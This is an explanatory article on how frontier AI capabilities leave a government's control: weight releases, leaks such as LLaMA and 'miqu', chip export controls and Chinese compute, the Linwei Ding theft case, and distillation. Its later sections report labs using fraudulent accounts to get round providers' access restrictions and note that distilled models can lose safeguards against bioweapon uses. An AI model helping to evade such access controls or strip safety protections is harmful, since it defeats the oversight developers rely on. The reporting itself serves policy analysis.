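# Leaks of frontier AI capabilities from labs outside a national government's reach

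## What a leak is, and what a government can and cannot reach

Frontier AI models are the most capable artificial intelligence models at a given date. A few companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China. A government can license, inspect or forbid what labs on its own territory do, but it has much less power over labs abroad. A frontier capability leaks when it passes beyond a government's control. This happens when a developer publishes a model, someone steals or loses one, or a rival copies what it can do. People who argue about AI policy often assume that if one country holds a model back, someone abroad will release an equivalent anyway. That assumption combines several predictions, which depend on what a model is and on who has power over the people and machines that produce it.

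### Weights, training and running a model

Current AI models are neural networks, which are made of many simple, connected computing units. A model's weights are the numbers that fix how strongly each unit acts on the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set these numbers. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model with selected examples and with rewards for good answers. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

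Training produces a file. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means loading that file onto chips, entering a question and computing an answer. This takes far less hardware than training, though the largest models still need substantial computing power and expertise. Running a model also requires components beyond the file. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, a March 2026 paper, reserves the term "open-weight" for models whose developers also supply the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into the units the network reads), a full account of the network's design and enough code to run it. The training data and training code may stay private, so outsiders can run and alter these models but cannot rebuild them from scratch. For that reason, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) object in *Beyond the Binary* to calling them "open source".

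### Why nobody can recall a published file

Developers of closed models keep the weights on machines they control. Users reach the model through an app or a programming interface, and some may adjust it to their needs, but they never hold the weights. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer who hosts a model can monitor its use, limit the number of requests, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut off a customer or discontinue the model. Access can therefore end within days, as it did in June 2026, when an American export directive led Anthropic to disable two of its models for customers worldwide.

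None of those powers applies to a copy that someone has downloaded. In 2024 Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM 2 and took it down a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media reported that several people had already downloaded the model and put it back online. Removing a model from hosting sites does make many casual users give up, as Bengio and colleagues point out, but determined users find another copy. Licence terms are also a weak substitute for control. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese users put Meta's open-weight models to military use although the licence prohibited it.

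Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can never take them back once published. Their point has some added credibility because one of the two organisations behind the framework is Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own models' weights. They add that the developer cannot see who runs a copy or for what purpose, and that when it finds a flaw, it can offer a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

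### Four kinds of leak

**Release** is a developer's deliberate publication of weights. The developer chooses the date, and until then it can change its mind or its government can overrule it.

**Theft** means taking or passing on a model's weights without the developer's permission. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. They must have meant break-ins, because people with legitimate access had leaked weights before. In 2023 a 4chan user posted a download link for LLaMA, which Meta had shared only with approved researchers and similar applicants. Vice noted that Meta did not deny the leak. In early 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online under the name "miqu". Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, according to The Decoder's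 *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

**Accidental loss** happens when the developer itself lets the weights out by mistake, through a badly secured server or a premature upload such as Microsoft's. An accident that exposes only information about a model does not qualify. Fortune (2026) found that Anthropic had left draft documents about an unreleased model in an unsecured data store, but the company said the material did not involve its AI systems. Readers of those drafts learned that a stronger model existed but could not run it.

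**Copying** transfers ability without the file. One route is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reported a security firm's claim that captured records of a model's reasoning could make distillation cheaper. The other route is know-how about making large training runs succeed, which engineers take with them when they change jobs. A copy is usually partial, and the copier still needs its own chips and staff.

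A lab abroad may also reach the same capability through its own research. This is independent invention rather than a leak, and better security at the first lab would not have prevented it. Outsiders often cannot tell the two apart. The R1 model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks, but benchmark scores don't show how a developer achieved them. If the second lab keeps its model closed, the world has two suppliers of the capability instead of one. The capability leaves both labs' control only if one of them publishes its model.

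Selling access to a model is not a leak either, even when the customers are foreign or hostile. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using the company's coding agent to spy on roughly thirty organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the episode at length. The spying did real harm, but Anthropic could see it because the model ran as a service. If the group had held the weights, Anthropic would have had nothing to observe. Access does make copying possible, since a model can be distilled from the answers that a service sells.

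### Reach

Reach is a government's practical power over a lab. It comes in degrees, because a government has several ways to exert that power, each with different limits.

| Lever | What a government can do with it | Where it gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Inspect, license, fine or close the lab; seize its machines | At the border |
| Staff | Forbid people to work on a project, share what they know or leave the country | Once they have emigrated |
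| Chips | Refuse to export hardware, or attach conditions | Chips already delivered keep working |
| Cloud services | Order a provider at home to drop a customer abroad | The lab owns a data centre or finds another provider |
| Funding | Block investment, or offer money on terms | Other investors step in |
| Customers | Close the home market to the lab's products | The lab earns little there |

Three invented cases show how the levers combine. In the first, a lab moves its headquarters abroad, much as the start-up Manus moved from China to Singapore. The old government's reach then depends more on where the engineers and chips are than on where the company is registered. If only the registered office moves, the government loses very little, because the engineers still live on its territory, where it can question them, stop them from travelling or treat the transfer of their work as an export.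 If the engineers and chips leave as well, it has only weaker forms of leverage, such as pressure on relatives at home or control over access to its market.

If a lab in a Gulf monarchy trains its models on imported American chips, the United States has no police there but can refuse the next shipment. The United Arab Emirates comes close to this case. It produced the open-weight Falcon models and agreed a framework with the United States for a five-gigawatt AI campus. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it had to accept American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return. A lab that hopes to train a successor has good reason to respect such terms. But if it uploads the weights of a finished model, the United States can only punish it afterwards, and the weights stay public. Control over chips therefore gives a government considerable power over a lab's future models,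 but little over a finished one beyond the threat of withholding chips later.

The last case is a volunteer group whose members live in twenty countries. It has no headquarters to raid and no revenue to cut off, and no single government has more than a few of its members within its borders. Groups of researchers have published models before. Bengio and colleagues list BLOOM, from the BigScience project, among the models whose weights, data and code anyone can download, subject to restrictions on use. But a frontier model needs tens of thousands of chips for weeks, and that much hardware has an owner, a power supply and a location. The government there can stop the run even if it can't reach most of the volunteers. If the volunteers only modify weights that somebody else has published, they need far fewer chips, and governments lose most of that control too.

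Reach also depends on which government is involved. American labs are outside Beijing's reach, Chinese labs are largely outside Washington's, and most other governments can command neither. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power for frontier AI and account for all fifty of the top-ranked models. They call these two countries producer states and all others, to varying degrees, dependent states. On their reading of the index, a national data centre does not end a state's dependence, because it mostly replaces reliance on American cloud companies with reliance on American suppliers elsewhere in the chain. Both producer states also depend on foreign chokepoints such as Taiwanese chip factories.

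### The claim as an argument

With these terms in place, "someone abroad will release it anyway" breaks down into five premises and a conclusion:

1. A lab out of the government's reach builds a model comparable to the one held back.
2. That lab wants to publish the weights.
3. Its own government lets it.
4. Publication comes in time for the planner's purpose.
5. The planner can run the model, and the model serves the purpose.

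Therefore the planner may count on the release.

The conclusion requires all five premises to hold, so moderate confidence in each does not justify confidence in the conclusion. If, for illustration, each premise had an 80 per cent chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all five holding would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. This calculation covers a single lab, and a defender of the claim can fairly reply that only one of many labs needs to publish. That reply is strong if the labs decide independently, but much weaker if most of the capable labs answer to the same government, since a single refusal at premise 3 would then stop them all.

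Theft bypasses premises 2 and 3, because once someone steals the weights, their release depends on the thief's wishes rather than the developer's wishes or its government's permission. An intelligence service that has obtained a rival's best model has strong reason to keep it to itself, so a theft helps other planners only if the thief publishes the weights. Accidental loss bypasses the same two premises without depending on a thief's decision, provided that somebody notices the file and spreads it. Copying makes premise 1 easier to satisfy but doesn't affect the others.

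Four kinds of planner rely on this argument or on its opposite. A state that depends on a foreign supplier wants a fallback in case it is cut off, and Woodward and Rogoyski advise such states to keep lawfully obtained weights and the hardware to run them. An official or developer who calls control futile argues that holding a model back gives up its benefits without preventing anything, and can point to the 1990s, when American limits on the export of strong encryption failed because the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software. A citizen who fears one government's monopoly hopes that published weights will counter it, a benefit that Tse and colleagues list as the diffusion of power. A defender, such as the security team of a hospital or a power grid, relies on the opposite of premise 4, expecting that attackers will have to wait some months for a comparable open-weight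 model, which leaves time to repair the weaknesses that the closed model has exposed.

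## Whether labs abroad have the computing power

A planner in Beijing can easily accept the first premise, that a lab out of reach can build a comparable model, because most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including the chips China makes itself. A planner who expects a Chinese lab to publish what an American lab holds back has less reason to accept the premise, because the United States has spent four years trying to limit China's supply of chips. In that case, the premise depends on how far the effort has worked.

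### How the chip controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. BIS often announces in advance how it will treat licence applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses nearly all of them, while under "case-by-case review" applicants have a real chance of approval.

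The United States separately restricts sales to China of the most advanced lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits onto silicon. These restrictions take years to show their effect, but they make it hard for Chinese factories to produce the chips that Chinese companies cannot buy.

Nvidia responded to the early chip rules by designing new chips just inside the limits. In October 2022 BIS restricted chips according to their arithmetic speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links, left the arithmetic speed almost unchanged and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. Chinese customers bought roughly 237,000 of them before BIS restricted those too in October 2023, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a supply-side count from a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 per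 cent of the arithmetic speed of its best chip at the time but very fast memory, so it suits running models better than training them. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before the United States required licences for them in April 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that the United States relented that July, and that the Chinese government then restricted the imports itself.

American policy loosened further that winter. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in return for a 25 per cent fee to the US government. In January 2026 BIS moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000, according to JD Supra. That limit allows the H200, which has the same processing power as the H100 but more memory, and excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. An independent laboratory in the United States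 must test the chips before shipment, among other conditions listed in Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). BIS still presumes denial when the chips would reach China from a third country.

The new policy could matter a great deal if sales were large. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. But reported sales were still small in July 2026, so the policy had changed China's position very little by then.

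### The ways round the controls

Besides legally imported chips, Chinese labs can use domestic chips, smuggled chips and rented data centres abroad. Analysts add these together by converting every chip into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same arithmetic. The estimates in the table are ChinaTalk's except where it names Epoch AI.

| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
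|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million |
| Smuggled chips, Epoch AI | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers have supplied worldwide. ChinaTalk also published a count that added up the workloads of China's AI industry and reached almost the same number, though its author conceded that both counts could be wrong in ways that cancel out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Chinese companies a lower share, just over 5 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, because it counts only chips they own and excludes smuggled ones.

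**Domestic chips** come mainly from Huawei. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output for the year, which should equal 23 million H100s. Huawei's best chip does about half the arithmetic of an H100. The lithography controls explain part of the gap: SMIC, China's leading chip factory, fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the Taiwanese process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. The tighter limit in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch AI assumes it will use up the stockpile this year. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay near 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

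Chinese companies are nevertheless training some large models on domestic chips. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) mention in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, their account of an AI conference in Shanghai, that Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei hardware. Triolo thinks Huawei's new system, which links up to 8,192 chips to work like one computer, could be a "game changer" once leading developers have tested it. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that is technically plausible.

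**Rented data centres** are probably the largest source and the least well documented. Distance does not seem to prevent Chinese labs from using them for large training runs, because the chips exchange data mostly with one another inside the data centre, and an engineer in Beijing only has to send instructions and receive results. ChinaTalk doubted that the labs could do this, citing the delay in sending data over long distances. People in the industry told Graylin that frontier training in China still relies largely on Blackwell-class chips, which labs use through partners abroad. American rules generally allowed this until November 2026.

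Under a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another restricted country, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An H100 is rated at 15,800 TPP, so the threshold is roughly 750 chips. Each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and a well-run project might use 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 750 chips would need about two years to complete a run as large as China's largest so far.

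The rule also applies to chips already installed in a data centre if the operator starts using them for such customers. It therefore extends American reach over hardware that has left the country, though it relies mainly on the threat of cutting off future supply. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that operators with Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or face restrictions on later exports. BIS will judge applications case by case, so nobody yet knows whether the rule will cut off Chinese labs or mainly add paperwork.

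**Smuggling** adds several hundred thousand H100-equivalents, on either estimate. Epoch AI used two methods. It added up the chips reported as diverted or missing in indictments and news investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and then adjusted for false allegations and undetected shipments. It also multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by their likely sales. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000. Both rest on guesses about how much smuggling is detected, and ChinaTalk's estimate uses some of the same sources, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Trade records give more independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggled chips may be less useful than legally bought ones, because Nvidia will not service a large cluster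 of them when parts fail.

### The size of the gap

As of October 2026, the Chinese models with the most training compute had used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP), according to ChinaTalk (2026), which cites Epoch AI. That is a fifth of the level at which Beijing proposes to require export licences. Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 25 times as much as those Chinese models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, uses the same figure for Grok 4 when comparing American and Chinese models.

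That factor is only a rough guide to the difference in capability. Grok 4 is more than a year older than the Chinese figure, so a comparison with the newest American models might show a wider gap. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, in which case the factor of 25 overstates the advantage that the extra computing gave it. Labs also need computing power beyond the final training run, since they spend most of their computing budget on experiments. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

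China has the hardware for one much larger run. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds chips equal to 81,000 H100s. At 40 per cent use, they would perform about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, enough to match Grok 4's training total in six months. Huawei's less mature software would probably make the run longer, and a lab would have to take over the whole site from its other users. The world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about fourteen times Horinger's capacity and could do the same work in two weeks. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A Chinese lab with government backing could therefore probably repeat a 2025 American training run, but American labs would have advanced further by the time it finished.

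### Why the models are closer than the chips

Chinese models look much closer to American ones on benchmarks than a factor of 25 would suggest. In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis called Chinese labs "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Days later Moonshot AI, a Chinese company with about 300 employees, released Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reported that early assessments put it level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

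Part of the explanation is a design called mixture of experts, in which the model sends each token, or piece of text, to a few specialised parts of the network and leaves the rest idle. Training compute is approximately 6 × active parameters × tokens, where active parameters are the weights used for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has a trillion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. If every parameter had been active, training would have taken about 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Luong gives 1.5 × 10²⁵, which implies that only about 70 billion parameters were active at a time. The design thus cut the training compute for a model of that size by a factor of about fourteen.

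A sparse model is not as good as a dense one with the same total number of parameters, so the real saving is smaller. One estimate in *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* is that Kimi K3's very sparse design has the effect of six times more compute. If that applied to a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, it would be equivalent to 1.2 × 10²⁶, about a quarter of Grok 4's figure. But this comparison leaves out any gain Grok 4 got from sparsity. Luong points out that leading models everywhere now use mixture of experts, so sparsity can explain a Chinese advantage only to the extent that Chinese labs use it more aggressively.

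Better algorithms raise the same difficulty. Moonshot claims that Kimi K3 uses compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Moonshot releases 2.8 trillion parameter Kimi K3* (2026). *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* describes one of the changes, a new way of passing information between the model's layers, which matched the standard method's performance with 20 per cent less training compute. But Moonshot publishes its methods, so American labs can adopt them. Epoch AI argues that a tenfold difference in hardware remains tenfold if both sides make the same improvement. It adds in its newsletter that labs with more computing power can test more ideas, and that Google and OpenAI developed many of the most important ideas.

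Distillation mostly helps the follower, because the leader has no stronger model to copy. Epoch AI's evidence is patchy. It includes DeepSeek's experiments, in which smaller models trained on R1's answers kept much of its ability in mathematics but less of it on graduate-level science questions. The newsletter's guess is that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by several times, though probably not ten. If the saving were fivefold, the factor of 25 would shrink to five. Some of the remaining closeness may come from the benchmarks, because distilled models can do well on popular tests and worse on tasks those tests do not cover. The American labs could make distillation harder by keeping their best models for themselves or for selected customers.

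### What happens as training gets cheaper

Better algorithms and chips lower the cost of reaching any given capability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of this, which operate at the same time. An "access effect" lets more developers afford a capability that only the leaders could afford before. A "performance effect" lets everyone, including the leaders, build a better model with the computing power they already have. People who say control is futile usually have the access effect in mind, while people who say followers can never catch up are thinking of the performance effect.

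Suppose a leader trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations and a follower trains one with 2 × 10²⁵, or 1/25 as many, and efficiency triples every year for both. Suppose also that the leader's computing power grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found for the most notable models since 2010. The follower matches the leader's original model when its growth in computing power, multiplied by the gain in efficiency, reaches 25.

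| Yearly growth of the follower's computing power | Time to match the leader's original model | Leader's advantage in computing power after one year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 months | 103-fold |
| Twofold | 22 months | 51-fold |
| 4.1-fold, like the leader's | 15 months | 25-fold |

Even a follower with no new chips reaches the old frontier within three years. A follower whose computing power grows as fast as the leader's reaches it in fifteen months, although the gap between them stays the same. If distillation gave this second follower a one-time fivefold saving in computing power, the delay would fall to about eight months. The efficiency rate is an assumption, and neither capability nor progress is as smooth as the calculation implies. But the calculation suggests that the first premise usually becomes true given enough time. If the planner needs a model that can do what today's best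 closed model does, a Chinese lab will probably be able to build one. A planner who needs whatever is best on the day of release has much less reason for confidence. The shorter delays also depend on growth in computing power, which the November 2026 rule could slow.

### Labs outside the United States and China

Mistral has easier access to chips than any Chinese lab, because the United States does not require licences to export chips to France. A lack of money limits it instead. Mistral says it trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 H200s. If the run lasted three months, it used about 10²⁵ operations, half as many as the largest Chinese runs. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of keeping up with the best models multiplies by between 2 and 3.5 every year, so one large purchase would not keep Mistral at the frontier for long. Without much larger and continuing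 investment, it can only follow the frontier.

The Gulf states can afford advanced chips but need American permission to import them. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each to G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, on condition that both met security and reporting requirements. If a GB300 does about 2.5 times the arithmetic of an H100, each allocation is roughly as large as Huawei's Horinger site and could support a training run on the scale of Grok 4's in about half a year. The planned five-gigawatt campus in the Emirates would have almost thirty times Horinger's present power supply, although OpenAI and other American companies expect to use part of it. The November 2026 rule tightened the terms again. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that chips for the Emirates now need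 a licence unless the transaction involves only preapproved entities. An Emirati or Saudi lab could therefore come close to the frontier in hardware, but it would also need to recruit the researchers and would depend on Washington continuing to approve shipments.

Decentralised training over the internet would not need a single large site. In an ordinary run, thousands of chips exchange their results after every step, which requires very fast links. Decentralised methods let each participant train separately for many steps and then share a compressed summary of the changes. The largest such run known in March 2026 produced Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the formula above, that took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, a fortieth as many as the largest Chinese runs and a thousandth as many as Grok 4. With no additional hardware and a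 threefold yearly gain in efficiency, a network of that size would need more than six years to match Grok 4. Because these networks are starting small, they can grow much faster than that, but for now they lag far behind.

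## How know-how and weights leave a lab without permission

A lab with too few chips can partly compensate by learning what a leading lab already knows, from its former engineers, its stolen documents or its models' answers. A thief who takes the weights doesn't need to train a model. Developers and governments try to prevent these losses, but their tools work much better against some than others.

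### What know-how is and how it travels

Know-how includes the recipe for a training run, such as the mix of code, books and web pages in the data and how fast the weights change at each stage. It also includes how to prepare the data, from removing duplicates to writing the tasks and rewards for post-training. Failed experiments, which researchers rarely publish, are useful too. If a lab has tested twenty ideas and kept two, a newcomer that knows the results can skip the other eighteen. A newcomer that expected to spend three quarters of its computing budget on experiments would save more than a third of the whole budget if inside knowledge let it skip half of them.

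Some know-how spreads openly, because Chinese labs describe many of their methods in papers and other labs build on them. According to an analysis cited in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a few Chinese labs extract abilities from American models, and other Chinese labs then pick these up from published techniques and weights. Sanctions on those few labs would not easily stop that spread.

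People who change jobs also take unwritten knowledge with them. California, where most of the leading American labs are, does not enforce noncompete agreements, so know-how moves quickly between those labs. Less of it seems to move to China. Epoch AI puts early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at about twice DeepSeek's, even after adjusting for purchasing power, and guesses that this partly explains why the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. But a few well-placed people could still transfer enough know-how to cause a serious loss.

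### Controls on people who know things

Trade-secret law is the main restraint on departing staff. In the United States, a company has to show that the information was secret, that secrecy made it valuable and that the company took reasonable measures to protect it. The law does not stop engineers from using their general skills in a new job, and it allows competitors to discover the same information independently. It therefore works better against staff who copy files than against those who remember which experiments failed.

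If a technology needs an export licence, an American employer generally also needs one to share it with a foreign employee inside the United States. Export rules treat this as sending the technology to that person's home country. Permanent residents are exempt. According to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), the Commerce Department imposed a much blunter rule in June 2026, barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from two of the company's models. It lifted the restrictions after about three weeks of talks.

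Such rules can also drive knowledge abroad. In 1950 the United States accused Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist working in California, of communist sympathies. It restricted his movements for five years and then let him leave for China, where he led the missile programme.

China tries to keep its AI experts at home. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. According to FDD, Chinese authorities were still investigating in July 2026 whether Manus had broken export-control law when it tried to leave the country. Travel limits make it harder for a foreign lab to hire someone, but they do little to contain what that person has already published.

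### The theft from Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Starting in May 2022, he spent about a year uploading more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. He took know-how about building and running a training cluster rather than a trained model.

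While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another, Zhisuan. He circulated a Zhisuan document that mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said he had an intern use his identification card at Google while he was in China, to make him appear to be at work. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning.

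In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage carries a longer maximum sentence than trade secret theft, and prosecutors have to prove that the thief intended to benefit a foreign government or knew that the theft would. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts in August because the evidence did not show that Ding had known or intended this when he took the files. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too low for such a serious theft.

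The Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage charges, and Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three companies linked to it. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, The Straits Times reported in *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

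The outcome is discouraging for a government that wants to contain know-how. Almost three years passed between the download and the sentence, long enough for anything useful in the files to spread. Ding had been a permanent resident since 2021, so the export rules on foreign staff would not have covered him. The United States could prosecute him only because he was still in California when the FBI arrested him in March 2024. However, Zhisuan never became known for a leading model. The arrest may have cut its plans short, but the company also needed chips and an experienced team, which the files would not have supplied.

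### How distillation works

Distillation needs no insider. In its original form, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described in 2015, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token. If the teacher gives token *x* the probability *p(x)* and the student gives it *q(x)*, training adjusts the student's weights to minimise −Σ *p(x)* log *q(x)*. If the teacher completes "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra at 90 per cent and Sydney at 8 per cent, the student learns the right answer and also which wrong answer the teacher gives the highest probability.

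Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that distillation today usually relies on a model's text alone, because companies that sell access to a model normally don't return the full set of probabilities. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a model from Alibaba. Reuters found this example while reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

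Distillation is legal in itself, and American labs use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of its terms of service.

### What distillation can and cannot transfer

Distillation works best for skills that show up in a single answer, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a short program, and less well for long tasks. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that leading labs now train their models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and receives rewards for success. A model that only imitates the finished behaviour tends to do badly over many steps.

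Suppose the student has a small chance *e* of a mistake at each step of a task with *T* steps, and that it cannot recover because the teacher rarely made that mistake and so never showed how to correct it. A mistake at the first step spoils all *T* steps, a mistake at the second spoils *T* − 1, and so on. The expected number of spoiled steps is then at most *e* × *T*(*T* + 1)/2. With one mistake in a thousand steps, a ten-step task loses about 0.06 steps on average, while a hundred-step task loses about five, roughly ninety times as many. A developer can reduce the problem by letting the student practise on its own, but this practice requires chips.

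Popular benchmarks often consist of short questions, which helps explain why they can make a distilled model look more capable than it is. According to ASIS International, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memo that distillation produces models that seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's protections against uses such as developing biological weapons. If the distilled model's developer publishes it, anyone can use its abilities without those protections.

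### The accusations of 2026

According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers. The same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

| Developer | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Main abilities targeted |
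|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning; grading other models' answers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Using tools and computers, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and coordinating tools |

Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was under way. Anthropic says that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

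Although large for a customer, these numbers are small for a training run. If the average answer had 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would yield 32 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 36 trillion that Alibaba used to train Qwen3-Max. The three companies therefore cannot have built their models from scratch on this material. They could have used it in post-training, where a few good examples can make a large difference, as the Shanghai project's researchers hoped. The volume alone does not show how much the models improved.

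In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused companies. It claims that these companies have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy.

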